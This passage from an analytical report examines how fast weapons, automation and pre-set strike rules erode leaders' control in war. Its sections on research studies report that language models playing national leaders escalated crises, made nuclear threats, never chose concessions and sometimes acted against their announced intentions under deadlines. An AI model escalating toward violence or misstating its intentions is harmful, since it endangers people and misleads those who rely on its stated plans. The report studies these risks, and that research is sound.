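The table also shows that the slowest weapon leaves the least warning time, because it flies so low. Comparisons that favour hypersonic missiles usually measure time from launch. Atlantic Council's *A vision for US hypersonic weapons* (2025) does this for an attack on a ship from several hundred miles away. An ordinary cruise missile takes up to an hour to arrive and a hypersonic one takes ten minutes or less, but the ship's crew benefits from the extra time only if it knows about the launch.

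### What satellites add

Since the 1970s, the United States and Russia have had satellites that detect missile launches. These satellites pick up the infrared light that hot rockets give off, and a glider is launched on a large rocket like any other long-range missile. The American satellites routinely spotted Iraqi Scuds, which are much smaller, during the Gulf War of 1990–91. Launch detection therefore doesn't depend on the radar horizon.

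Satellites can also track the glide by its heat. Tracy and Wright calculated that a glider's surface would be well over 1,000°C at the start of a long glide, whereas a ballistic warhead coasting through space is usually below room temperature. A glider that began at 6 km a second would be bright enough for the older American satellites to detect from directly overhead for 19 minutes, during which it would cover about three-quarters of its maximum range. Newer satellites should see it for almost the whole glide.

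Michael Griffin, then the Pentagon's head of research, sounded far less confident in 2018. Sayler reports that he said hypersonic targets are 10 to 20 times dimmer than what the United States normally tracks from geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up. This conflicts with the calculation less than it seems to, because those satellites mostly watch rocket exhaust, and something much dimmer than a rocket plume can still be detected. But guiding an interceptor requires a more precise and continuous track than warning a president does, and the United States put two prototype tracking satellites into orbit in February 2024 to address this gap in tracking.

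Whether gliders cut warning time depends a good deal on who is defending. DIACC's *Hypersonic Aircraft*, published by a conference of air force chiefs in Dubai, says they do so only if the warning system waits for the missile to cross the radar horizon. Most governments have no launch-detection satellites of their own and depend on an ally to pass on a warning. Even Russia had a gap in satellite coverage in 2015, after its old satellites failed and before the first replacement reached orbit. RAND was worried about these missiles spreading to smaller powers, and its argument is much stronger there than in the three-way contest to which others applied it.

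### Flight times

A glider takes a shorter route than a ballistic warhead, which climbs more than 1,000 km, but air drag slows the glider down. In Tracy and Wright's simulation, which used the same rocket for every missile, the glider arrived modestly sooner than a ballistic missile on the usual high arc but later than one on a depressed trajectory, a deliberately low, flat path. They conclude that gliders are unlikely to meaningfully reduce the time to respond.

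The Pentagon disputed their findings, and Breaking Defense (2021) questioned whether the HTV-2, which last flew in 2011, was a good guide to newer designs. But there is a limit to how much time a better design could save. The simulated glider began its glide 10.1 minutes after launch and 3,100 km downrange. It needed roughly another 16 minutes to reach a target 5,000 km further on, or 26 in total. A perfect glider that lost no speed in levelling off or gliding, and kept going at 7.1 km a second, would cover the last 5,000 km in just under 12 minutes, for a total of about 22. Better engineering could therefore save perhaps four minutes on this route, which is not enough to cut a flight from half an hour to six minutes.

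Other estimates fit this. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026) examines weapons that enter orbit and come down before completing a circuit. China reportedly tested one with a glider in August 2021. The paper finds that a long glide would take more than 20 minutes and so would not suit a short-warning attack. The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Hypersonic Weapons and Alternatives* (2023) gives 15 to 30 minutes for non-nuclear strikes from thousands of kilometres away. It also finds that ballistic missiles with steerable warheads could offer the needed speed, accuracy and range. It estimates that buying 300 of them and running them for 20 years would cost $13.4 billion, against $17.9 billion for comparable hypersonic missiles.

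Leaders have faced very short warning times for decades. Soviet submarines carrying nuclear missiles began patrolling off the American coasts in the late 1960s. A missile launched from 2,000 km away takes about 12 minutes to arrive on an ordinary arc, while one that flew low and averaged 4.5 km a second would take a little over seven. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that a president would have six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen. He left office in 1989, long before any country had deployed an intercontinental glider.

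However, a missile's ability to fly a low, or depressed, trajectory doesn't mean that anyone has tested that ability or plans to use it. A depressed trajectory needs more energy than the usual high arc to cover the same distance. A government that built its procedures around the high arc would still get a few minutes' less warning of a glider.

### Detection, assessment and choice

A few minutes can matter more than the total flight time suggests, because leaders can use only part of the warning time to decide. Warning time has three parts: detection, assessment and choice. Detection runs from the launch until a sensor reports it. Assessment includes checking the report, estimating what is coming and contacting the leader. Choice, the only part that is decision time, is what remains after subtracting the time that forces need to carry out the order.

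If detection takes one minute, assessment six, and carrying out an order eight, a 35-minute missile flight leaves a leader 20 minutes to decide. These numbers are illustrative, since the real ones are secret or vary from case to case. A 25-minute flight leaves only ten minutes. The flight is less than a third shorter, but the time to decide is halved because the other steps take as long as before. A 12-minute flight leaves no time, so the leader must either have decided in advance or accept that the response will come after the missile lands.

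This is why even a modest increase in missile speed may not be harmless. It is also why a government can gain decision time by shortening one of the other steps. If a satellite reports a launch five minutes before radar could have detected it, the leader gains five minutes, provided that officers believe the report.

Much of the writing about compressed timelines is about machines and crews. A second paper in DIACC's collection describes the aim as shortening the time a defensive system has to assign sensors and interceptors before the missile arrives. Air-defence officers do this under standing orders, and a cabinet would not take part even if the missile were slower. A head of government is short of time only if they have a decision of their own to make before the missile lands. The clearest case is deciding whether to launch nuclear missiles before incoming ones destroy them. A country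 whose submarines would survive the attack can wait, and several proposals to lengthen nuclear decision time start from this point.

### Not knowing the target or the warhead

Even if satellites detect a launch within a minute and track the glider all the way, giving leaders nearly the full flight time as warning, leaders may still not know where it is going. Trackers can predict a ballistic warhead's destination early in its flight, but a glider can turn far to either side, although every turn reduces its speed and range. A missile that appears to be heading for an air base may therefore be heading for the capital, or for a different country.

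Tracy and Wright argue that this uncertainty is tightly limited. By the time the newer satellites lost sight of the glider, it would have slowed so much that it could travel only another 400 km forwards or 200 km sideways, leaving a danger area about the size of Pennsylvania. Ground radar would then pick it up. Their argument is persuasive for the last few minutes of flight, but leaders who have to choose before impact need to know where the glider is heading earlier, when it is fast and could still reach many more places. Of the three steps, detection happens on time, but assessment may finish too late for leaders to choose.

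Satellites also can't tell whether a missile carries a nuclear or conventional warhead, and more time to track it would hardly help. American hypersonic weapons are mostly designed for conventional warheads, while Russian and Chinese ones may carry nuclear warheads. Ballistic and cruise missiles that can carry either kind create the same problem, but with a glider the target is uncertain too. Officers can still reason from the number of missiles, as Petrov did in 1983, because a country would be unlikely to start a nuclear war with a single missile of any type.

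### Warning in practice

Russia first fired the Kinzhal, which it calls a hypersonic missile, at Ukraine in March 2022. Most analysts class it as an air-launched ballistic missile. Ukraine responded by sounding sirens across much of the country whenever a MiG-31K, a fighter able to carry the missile, took off. This gave people time to reach a shelter before any missile was launched, but it also sent millions of people to shelters for flights that ended without a launch.

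The claim of a few minutes' warning was accurate where no such sign existed. In March 2024, people in Kyiv heard explosions almost as soon as the sirens started. Ukrainian experts attributed the attack to Zircon hypersonic cruise missiles fired from Crimea, roughly 600 km away. A missile flying at 2 km a second covers that distance in five minutes. Civilians and air-defence crews had to act in that time, but Ukraine's president had no decision about peace or war to make before the missiles landed, because the country had already been at war for two years.

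The Oreshnik was a harder test because it is a type of ballistic missile that can carry nuclear warheads. Russia fired one without explosives at the city of Dnipro on 21 November 2024, and Ukrainian intelligence put its flight time at about 15 minutes. The Kremlin's spokesman said that Moscow had sent Washington an automatic warning half an hour before the launch, through a channel set up to reduce nuclear risks, and American officials confirmed receiving brief notice. If his timing was right, the warning came about 45 minutes before impact, three times as early as a perfect sensor could have given it. The message could also tell the Americans whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead, which no sensor can determine, but they had to believe it. Russia fired another Oreshnik at the Lviv region in January 2026.

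The closest thing to a test of how leaders respond with little warning came in March 2022, when India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan, which also has nuclear weapons. The missile was supersonic, which is slower than hypersonic, but it spent less than four minutes in Pakistani airspace. Pakistan's air force tracked it but could not have known what it carried, and no cabinet could have met in time. Pakistan did not fire back. The missile came down near the town of Mian Channu without killing anyone, and India admitted the mistake two days later.

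## War games and experiments on fast-moving crises

When the stray Indian missile landed in Pakistan in 2022, the people deciding how to respond held back. Two neighbouring countries could instead leave the response to software. One might program its batteries to shoot at any drone that comes within 20 km, and the other might program its drones to strike the nearest air base when fired on. Each rule is a sensible way for an army to protect itself, but together they could turn one stray drone into a raid on an air base within minutes, before either prime minister has heard about it.

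Strategists use the term "flash war" for inadvertent escalation between two sides' software. The name comes from the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped around a trillion dollars off the American stock market in minutes. Share prices recovered, but a war would be harder to undo. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2021) reports that Chinese scholars write of a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans of "hyperwar", both meaning combat too fast for people to control. It warns that leaders might then lose control over escalation and find the war harder to end. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the same fear but notes that researchers have done little to test it.

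No known war has started this way, so the evidence comes from games, surveys and simulations.

### RAND's game with autonomous forces

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND report by Yuna Wong and eight colleagues, drew on a war game with human players. The game was set in a future where China was the dominant power in its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. Every side had AI and autonomous systems, and the players could choose how much autonomy to give them.

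Wong described the game in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). Her team had wondered whether robots might destroy only each other, in which case perhaps nobody would care. But the fighting escalated until people died, and she said "it was a different game after that". The machines escalated in ways the players did not expect and could not manage. According to the report, the speed of the autonomous systems caused inadvertent escalation in the game.

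The players also changed how independently their weapons could act to show resolve, much as a government in 1914 might have called up reservists. But the autonomy setting also determines what a weapon does the next time it encounters something unexpected. A player who raised it to look determined was giving up control over the next incident, at the point in the crisis when an incident was most likely to matter.

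The other side also has to understand the message, and RAND expects machines to be worse than people at this, especially when an opponent is trying to de-escalate. Burgess Laird, who contributed to the report, describes a scenario in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). An army slows its attacks to leave room for negotiation, but weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity treat the lull as a chance to advance.

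Laird also thinks that fast weapons could cause escalation before anyone fires them. A government that fears losing most of its forces in a sudden attack has a reason to strike first. In his example, set in the Baltic around 2030, NATO sends swarms of autonomous weapons against Russian air defences in Kaliningrad to help drive out an invasion force. Russia's nuclear forces rely on some of the same radars and command networks, so Moscow might mistake the raid for the start of an attack on its nuclear weapons and use them while it still could. Piloted aircraft would also create this danger, but autonomous swarms would make it worse if they destroyed the radars faster than NATO could explain what it was doing.

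RAND calls its report exploratory and recommends more games, which seems right. One game can show that a chain of events is possible and that none of the players expected it, but not how often it would happen. Somebody also had to decide how weapons that did not exist would behave, so the escalation partly reflects that person's assumptions. The players also had little experience with such systems, whereas a navy that had used them for ten years might know which settings not to change.

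### Why a leader might give up control

In RAND's game, the players lost control partly because they wanted to look determined. A leader might go further and give up control on purpose. The economist Thomas Schelling compared nuclear brinkmanship to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash.

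A nuclear threat against another nuclear power has a similar weakness, because carrying it out would probably be suicidal and everybody knows it. A computer programmed to retaliate would launch anyway. The Soviet Union partly automated retaliation with a system called Dead Hand. If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and it had lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker, who made the final decision.

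Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested whether full automation would make a threat more believable. They asked British citizens and members of parliament to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. Respondents then read an explicit threat from Putin to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In one version Putin would decide whether to launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically. Each member of the public read one version, while the MPs read both.

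| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely if NATO defied the threat? | Yes, by about 12 percentage points | Yes | No clear difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Did it make people less willing to defy the threat? | Yes (20% strongly opposed to defying it, against 10.9%) | No clear difference | Yes (support for defying it about 9 points lower) |
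| Did it make an accidental launch seem more likely? | Yes, by about 13 points | Yes | No clear difference |

The MPs thought the automated threat was no more likely than a non-automated one to end in a nuclear attack, but they were still less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have thought voters would more easily forgive them for backing down to a machine.

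The effect was also small. Compared with the vague warning, an explicit threat that Putin controlled himself raised the MPs' opposition to defying him by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, and automating the threat added another 0.18. A leader could therefore get about two-thirds of the benefit by making the threat explicit, without giving up any control.

The survey measured how people respond to a threat, but a leader deciding whether to automate one would have other concerns. In the scenario, British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government would struggle to prove that its computer would fire and had no hidden override. The leader would also have to accept the risk that the system would fire on a false alarm, with no officer like Petrov to catch the error.

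Leaders are still tempted to give up control to gain an advantage in bargaining, which complicates the usual picture in which speed takes control away from them. A leader who does this has formally decided everything, but has done so in advance and cannot reconsider.

### Language models as national leaders

Researchers can put large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, through dozens of simulated nuclear crises, which they can't do with real presidents. Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had five models run eight invented countries and scored how far their actions escalated the conflict. All five escalated, often unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

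*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a game about a US-China crisis in 2026. An American carrier group faced a crowd of small Chinese militia boats, and the scenario included a misfire and a weapon that could fire automatically. Players could choose among 21 actions over two moves, and the models and experts agreed on about half of them.

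They differed systematically on the rest, and the differences depended on which model was playing. The models' aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion among the players or asked only for the team's decision. The simulated discussions contained little real interaction, and the models failed to reflect the backgrounds and preferences of the individual players they were meant to imitate. This matters for anyone who hopes to study cabinets with models, because Kennedy's advisers argued with each other and changed their minds during their week of meetings.

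The models in both studies are now old. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer ones and much longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

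In every game, at least one side made nuclear threats or put its nuclear forces on alert. Eight of the 30 actions available to the models were concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, but no model chose any of them, even when it was losing badly. After an opponent made a nuclear threat or launched a nuclear attack, the models de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

Every game ended with a winner, either by knockout or on the final balance between the two sides. A compromise that both governments could accept, like the one that ended the Cuban missile crisis, doesn't seem to have counted as a success for either side. The results therefore don't show that the models would rather destroy the world than compromise.

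### What deadlines did to the models

Twelve of the 21 games had a deadline, a turn on which the crisis would end. Having a deadline made a large difference to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4. The table leaves out the three games in which a model played against a copy of itself.

| Model | Without a deadline | With a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 wins, 0 losses | 2 wins, 4 losses |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses |
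| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 win, 3 losses | 3 wins, 5 losses |

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game that had a deadline. In games without one, it was so restrained that its opponents learned to take advantage of this. On a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, the median of its highest move in each game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one.

In one game about the survival of a regime, GPT-5.2 announced an escalation on turn 18 but then acted mildly. Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 tended not to follow through and predicted a conventional attack. On turn 19, one turn before the deadline, GPT-5.2 chose an expanded nuclear campaign, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The simulation escalated this to all-out nuclear war under a rule that occasionally replaced a player's action with a more extreme one to represent accidents. The same rule caused GPT-5.2's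 only other all-out attack, although some of Payne's footnotes describe both attacks as GPT-5.2's own choice. Gemini was the only model that deliberately chose all-out war.

GPT-5.2 won six of its twelve games against other models, all six in games with a deadline. If the deadline made no difference and the wins fell at random among the twelve games, this would happen about 3 percent of the time. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the probability of such a pattern appearing by chance in at least one of the three models checked is somewhat higher than 3 percent.

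A bigger problem is that the games with deadlines used different scenarios from the games without them. Those with deadlines included the crisis over regime survival and one about fear of a first strike, while those without included an alliance dispute. A leader might fight harder for the regime's survival with or without a deadline. Payne admits that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, but thinks the deadline is the better explanation because each model behaved consistently across scenarios. Running each scenario both with and without a deadline would separate the two effects much better.

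Even if he is right, the deadline did not leave the models less time to think, since they went through the same steps on the last turn as on the first. But a side that was behind on the final turn had lost for good and could no longer benefit from a reputation for restraint. The German generals who feared Russia's rearmament by 1917 felt this sort of pressure. The tournament did not test the different pressure on a president with six minutes to answer a radar warning, which is closer to that on the hurried gamblers in laboratory studies.

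### How much depends on the prompt

A model's behaviour in these games also depends on how researchers write the instructions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes two simple, non-technical changes to an earlier war game that substantially reduced escalation. This is encouraging for armed forces that want to use such models, but it makes the original results less informative about models in general. A few sentences of instruction could presumably also make a model more reckless, and an officer who writes them in a hurry may not know what effect they will have.

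Some traits seem to last from one version to the next. Payne points to an earlier tournament of simple cooperation games, covering nearly 32,000 decisions, in which OpenAI's models were also too trusting and Google's were also ruthless. But the deadline games show that such traits guarantee little about how a model will act under a deadline. A defence ministry that had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have judged it a cautious adviser, perhaps too cautious. Payne therefore wants safety tests to vary the time frame as well as the scenario and the opponent.

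## Strike limits set in advance: American drones and Israeli casualty thresholds

Armed forces also work from written instructions set in advance, which political leaders rely on when they can't approve every strike. These instructions usually cover who or what the forces may attack, where, how sure they must be that the target is there, and how many civilians they may put at risk. A commander checks each proposed strike against these conditions and can go ahead without calling the capital if it meets them. If it doesn't, the commander either drops the strike or refers it to somebody more senior.

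The laws of war apply whatever limits leaders set. Officers may attack only military targets, must take feasible precautions, and must judge that the expected harm to civilians is not excessive compared with the military advantage they hope to gain. Those terms are vague, so a government can loosen its own rules considerably and still maintain that it is obeying the law, as the United States and Israel have both done.

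### American rules since 2013

The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013), adopted under Barack Obama, covered strikes outside "areas of active hostilities", places such as Afghanistan where American forces were openly at war. The Pentagon or the CIA drew up a plan, officials and lawyers from several departments reviewed it, and the president approved it. The plan had to state how long the authority would last. Adding a named person to the target list took another review. If the cabinet-level officials all agreed, the head of the agency could approve the name after informing the president, but could not leave the decision to a deputy. The president decided if the officials disagreed or if the target was American. Officers then needed "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilian would be hurt, and had to conclude that capture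 was not feasible.

Donald Trump replaced these rules in 2017. Under the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017), agencies could propose a "persistent campaign" instead of separate strikes. Each proposal had to state who would approve strikes, how long the permission should last, and the "expected tempo". A few kinds of proposal, including attacks on a new group, needed the president's approval. Human Rights Watch (2017), relying on press reports, said that the new rules ended top-level vetting of individual strikes and that officers now needed only "reasonable certainty" that the target was there.

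The 2017 rules still required near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians, but they allowed exceptions. According to Gulf News' *Trump’s secret rules for drone strikes outside war zones disclosed*, Joe Biden's officials later found that the principles for some countries often kept this standard for women and children but accepted a lower one, reasonable certainty, for adult men.

Biden suspended the 2017 rules on his first day in office and issued his own in October 2022. Under the White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*, the president approved a plan for each country and every named target. Attacking anyone else required an exception from the president, who could write it into the country plan or grant it case by case. Approval of a named target lasted only until the next annual review, and strikes again required near certainty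 that no civilian would be harmed.

On 30 January 2025 Trump cancelled Biden's rules and brought back his own from 2017, as the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026) confirms. The next month his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a directive giving commanders more freedom to choose targets. A senior defence official quoted in CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* said the faster process could weaken terrorist groups sooner but inherently raised the risk of bad decisions and civilian deaths.

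Strikes in Somalia continued under every version, which allows a rough comparison. The first three counts in the table come from New America's *So This Is What ‘America First’ Looks Like* and the last from Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026).

| | 2013 rules (Obama) | 2017 rules (Trump) | 2022 rules (Biden) | 2017 rules again (Trump, since 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
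| Who approved strikes | President approved plans; agency heads could approve names if nobody objected | Whoever the approved proposal named | President approved plans and names | Local commanders |
| Certainty that the target is present | Near | Reasonable, according to press reports | Near | As in 2017 |
| Certainty that civilians are safe | Near | Near, but often only reasonable for men | Near | As in 2017 |
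| Strikes in Somalia during the president's term | 48 in eight years | 219 in four years | 51 in four years | At least 207 in about 18 months |

Strikes increased both times the rules became looser, but the rules were not the only cause. Defense One's *The Hidden Damage of Trump’s Secret War in Somalia* (2019) reports 13 strikes and raids in 2016 and 38 in 2017. In March 2017, Trump had declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which exempted them from Obama's rules several months before he replaced those rules. In 2025, 77 of the 132 strikes targeted the Somali branch of Islamic State while the United States was supporting a ground offensive by the regional government of Puntland. Another 54 targeted al-Shabaab, the local branch of al-Qaeda, and one targeted alleged arms traffickers. The 54 strikes against al-Shabaab alone are more than four times Biden's yearly average for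 all groups.

The counts also include strikes that none of these rules covered. When American or partner troops are in imminent danger, the regional command can order a defensive strike without asking the White House.

The evidence on civilian deaths is worse. Garowe Online's *US airstrikes in Somalia killed up to 174 people in 2025* (2025) cites New America's estimate that the 219 strikes of Trump's first term killed 6 to 31 civilians. New America's *How Many People Does the U.S. Assess it Killed in Somalia* reports that the military assessed that 18 strikes and one raid in 2023 killed 120 people, none of them civilians. Long War Journal notes that since 2025 the US Africa Command has sometimes published no casualty assessment.

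An investigation by The Guardian (2026) found that a strike on the farming town of Jamaame on 15 November 2025 killed at least 12 civilians, eight of them children (*Somali Civilian Deaths Intensify Scrutiny of US Operations*, 2026). Witnesses said that no al-Shabaab fighters had been there. The military acknowledges strikes in the area but not civilian deaths. If the finding is right, this one attack killed twice as many civilians as the lower estimate for Trump's whole first term.

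### Gaza from October 2023

At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, while Israeli troops were still fighting Hamas inside Israel, the military leadership authorized mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilians in each strike. The New York Times revealed the order in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), which drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt. They could sometimes risk five civilians, and only rarely ten or more.

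The Israeli military sorts strikes into four levels by how many civilian deaths they allow: none, up to 5, up to 10 or up to 20. The order made the highest level standard, even for strikes on the lowest-ranking fighters, whom the air force could now bomb at home with their families. Officers needed a senior commander's permission only for strikes near sensitive sites such as schools and clinics, and they regularly got it. Senior generals, or sometimes politicians, had to approve the few strikes on Hamas leaders that each endangered more than 100 civilians.

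Late on 8 October the high command added a second limit, which allowed all strikes together to endanger up to 500 civilians a day. Military officials described this as a precaution to hold down the number of strikes, though Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, thought officers might read it as a quota they had to fill. The high command removed the limit two days later.

Meanwhile the air force was running out of targets. Within days it had worked through much of its list of vetted people and places, and superiors encouraged many intelligence officers to propose a certain number of new ones each day. A system called the Gospel helped by automatically cross-referencing phone calls, satellite images and phone signals. Lavender, in Kingsley's account, was a database of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses. Some units confirmed a man as a militant only after overhearing him discuss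 his role in Hamas's military wing. In other units, three officers said, a listing in Lavender was enough.

The limit of 20 applied to an estimate that was often crude. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone signals to estimate what share of residents had left each one. Officers then typically assumed that a building had emptied at the same rate as its sector. On 16 November an air strike hit the Malaka family's house in Zeitoun, a largely empty part of Gaza City. Officers using this method would have estimated that only a handful of people were inside, so the strike could have complied with the limit. Two surviving brothers said that 52 people were there because relatives had moved in, and that at least 42 died, more than twice the limit.

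The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed after 7 October but said its methods had consistently followed the law. It called the war unprecedented and cited the scale of the Hamas attack, the tunnels, and fighters hiding among civilians. It also said that officers always verified the automated systems' output, and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

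The Israeli military later tightened the rules itself. From 5 November, officers needed special permission to risk more than 10 civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat. By late January, they needed it for nearly any strike that might kill civilians when the target was such a militant. Most of the bombing was over by then, since Israel had fired nearly 30,000 munitions in the first seven weeks, more than in the following eight months.

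### A limit on each strike doesn't limit the total

When rules limit the expected civilian deaths per strike, the total they allow is that limit multiplied by the number of strikes. With a limit of 20 and 100 strikes a day, officers could accept up to 2,000 expected civilian deaths a day without a new political decision. If the staff found twice as many targets, the figure would be 4,000.

Actual deaths were much lower. Gaza's health ministry counted more than 15,000 in the first two months, or roughly 250 a day. Israel disputes the ministry's figures, which don't separate fighters from civilians. Most strikes must have killed far fewer than 20 people, so something other than the limit was holding the total down, perhaps the supply of bombs and aircraft, or the supply of targets, which faster software increases.

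At the old reported pace of 50 targets a year, with five civilians at risk in each strike, a year of strikes would endanger 250 people. At 100 targets a day and the new limit of 20 civilians per strike, it would endanger 730,000, about a third of Gaza's population. The limit per strike is four times higher, while the number of targets is 730 times higher. This calculation exaggerates what happened, since the air force doesn't bomb every target that the staff proposes. Still, a minister who had argued only about the limit per strike would have missed most of the change.

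The short-lived daily cap instead limited the total number of civilians endangered to 500 a day. Officers could carry out 25 strikes that each endangered 20 people, or 100 that endangered an average of five. To strike more often, they would have had to take more care with each strike or ask for a higher cap.

The American standard has the same weakness, although it is much stricter. Neither Obama's rules nor Biden's defined near certainty as a number. If it means a 95 percent chance that a strike harms no civilians, then at 12 strikes a year, roughly Biden's pace, one strike would be expected to harm civilians about every 20 months. At 2025's pace of 132 strikes, six or seven would be expected to do so each year, even if every officer applied the standard perfectly.

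### Can better rules cope with surprises?

Several proposals would improve pre-set guidance, and they differ in how well they answer the objection that no list foresees every situation.

Machine-readable rules of engagement let software block or flag strikes that break the limits. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed such a filter for armed robots in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). Software is good at checking coordinates, dates and running totals. In mid-November 2023, Israel bombed a building to kill a money changer seven hours after officers had last checked where he was. He had left, and two women died. A program could easily block any strike based on a location more than half an hour old.

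But software can't easily tell whether a threat is imminent, or whether armed men outside a house are fighters or guards at a wedding. A soldier may hesitate in a situation the rules don't cover, whereas software continues unless someone has programmed it to stop. Machine-readable rules on their own are therefore the most vulnerable to situations nobody foresaw. They become safer if the software rejects any case it can't classify, but overloaded staff would be tempted to turn that setting off.

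Expiry dates work much better, because leaders need to predict only that something will change. Obama's plans had to state how long they would last, and under Biden, approval to target a named person lapsed unless it was renewed. But a one-year authority that would cover about a dozen strikes at Biden's pace in Somalia would cover 36,500 at 100 a day. An authority that lapsed after 500 strikes would return to ministers within five days at that rate, though they might renew it without much thought. It would also need an exception for troops under attack, so that it did not lapse in the middle of a battle, and commanders could stretch that exception.

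A cumulative cap doesn't require much foresight either. The number may well be wrong, especially on the first day of a war, but someone must decide whether to raise it when it is reached. For political control, that person has to be a minister. In Gaza the high command both set and removed the daily cap. A cap also needs an honest count, and 11 officers told Kingsley that even the military's reviews after strikes rarely tried to establish how many civilians had died. A count based on the estimates made before strikes would have recorded a handful of deaths at the Malaka house.

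Triggers send a decision back to a higher authority when a stated condition occurs. Under the White House rules of 2013, an agency that met unforeseen circumstances and a fleeting opportunity had to take a new plan to the president. This rule answers the objection most directly because the unforeseen case is itself the trigger, but it works only if officers recognise that a case is unforeseen. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes a similar idea in a bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand. Uncertain or anomalous AI outputs would go to a person for further review, but a wrong output that the system gave with confidence would not trigger that review.

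Triggers can also overwhelm the people they are meant to inform. If 5 percent of strikes go to a minister and each review takes 20 minutes, 100 strikes a day would take up an hour and 40 minutes of the minister's time, and 1,000 would take up almost 17 hours. At that rate, the minister would soon be approving strikes as quickly as the reviewers in Gaza did.

A trigger based on tempo would produce far fewer calls. The White House rules of 2017 already require American agencies to state an expected tempo, so a campaign that ran at twice the forecast tempo could go back to the president automatically. The published parts of the rules don't provide for this. They require a written report within 14 days of the end of a campaign, or when it comes up for renewal, whereas Obama's and Biden's rules required one within 48 hours of each operation.

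## Senior approval of autonomous weapons in the United States

Directive 3000.09, an internal Pentagon order, governs which autonomous weapons US forces may have. Ashton Carter, then the deputy defence secretary, issued it in November 2012, and Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, approved a revised version in January 2023. Certain weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again from three senior officials before forces field them.

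The directive sets up a procedure, and the military may use any weapon that passes it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that the directive does not ban weapons that kill without a human decision, though news reports have sometimes said it does.

### Which weapons count as autonomous

The Department of Defense's current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by whether the weapon or an operator selects the target. A weapon that selects its own targets counts as autonomous, even if an operator is watching and can call off the attack. The directive's term for a weapon supervised this way is "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon is supposed to engage only targets that an operator has selected, but its software may find and rank potential targets and choose when to fire.

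The operator may pick a group of targets, but it has to be a particular group, such as one formation of enemy tanks. A missile sent to hit whichever tanks of a certain model it encounters is autonomous, because the full set of tanks of that model is not a particular group.

These definitions don't depend on how long the operator thought. An officer who approves a name after 20 seconds, as reviewers in Gaza reportedly did, has still selected a target. Under the American definitions, a bomb guided to that man's house would be at most semi-autonomous and would need no senior review. The software that produced the name is harder to classify. If it isn't part of a weapon system, the directive doesn't apply to it, and if it is, a person still formally picks the target. Either way, senior review doesn't cover the decision-support systems that have probably done the most to speed up recent wars.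 The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, mines and unarmed drones.

Every weapon the directive covers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government explained that "appropriate" is flexible and can differ between weapons, types of warfare, and even functions of the same weapon. Human judgment doesn't require manual control. People must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but a commander could make all those decisions hours before it finds a target.

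### An imaginary drone

Suppose the US Air Force wants a drone called Lapwing. An officer assigns it a 20 km by 20 km square, and it circles there for up to six hours, looking for mobile air-defence radars. When it recognises one, it dives and explodes without anyone confirming the target.

The directive includes a flow chart with four questions. If the answer to any of them is yes, the weapon goes through the ordinary process for buying equipment, without senior review.

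| Question | Lapwing | A weapon that would get a yes |
|---|---|---|
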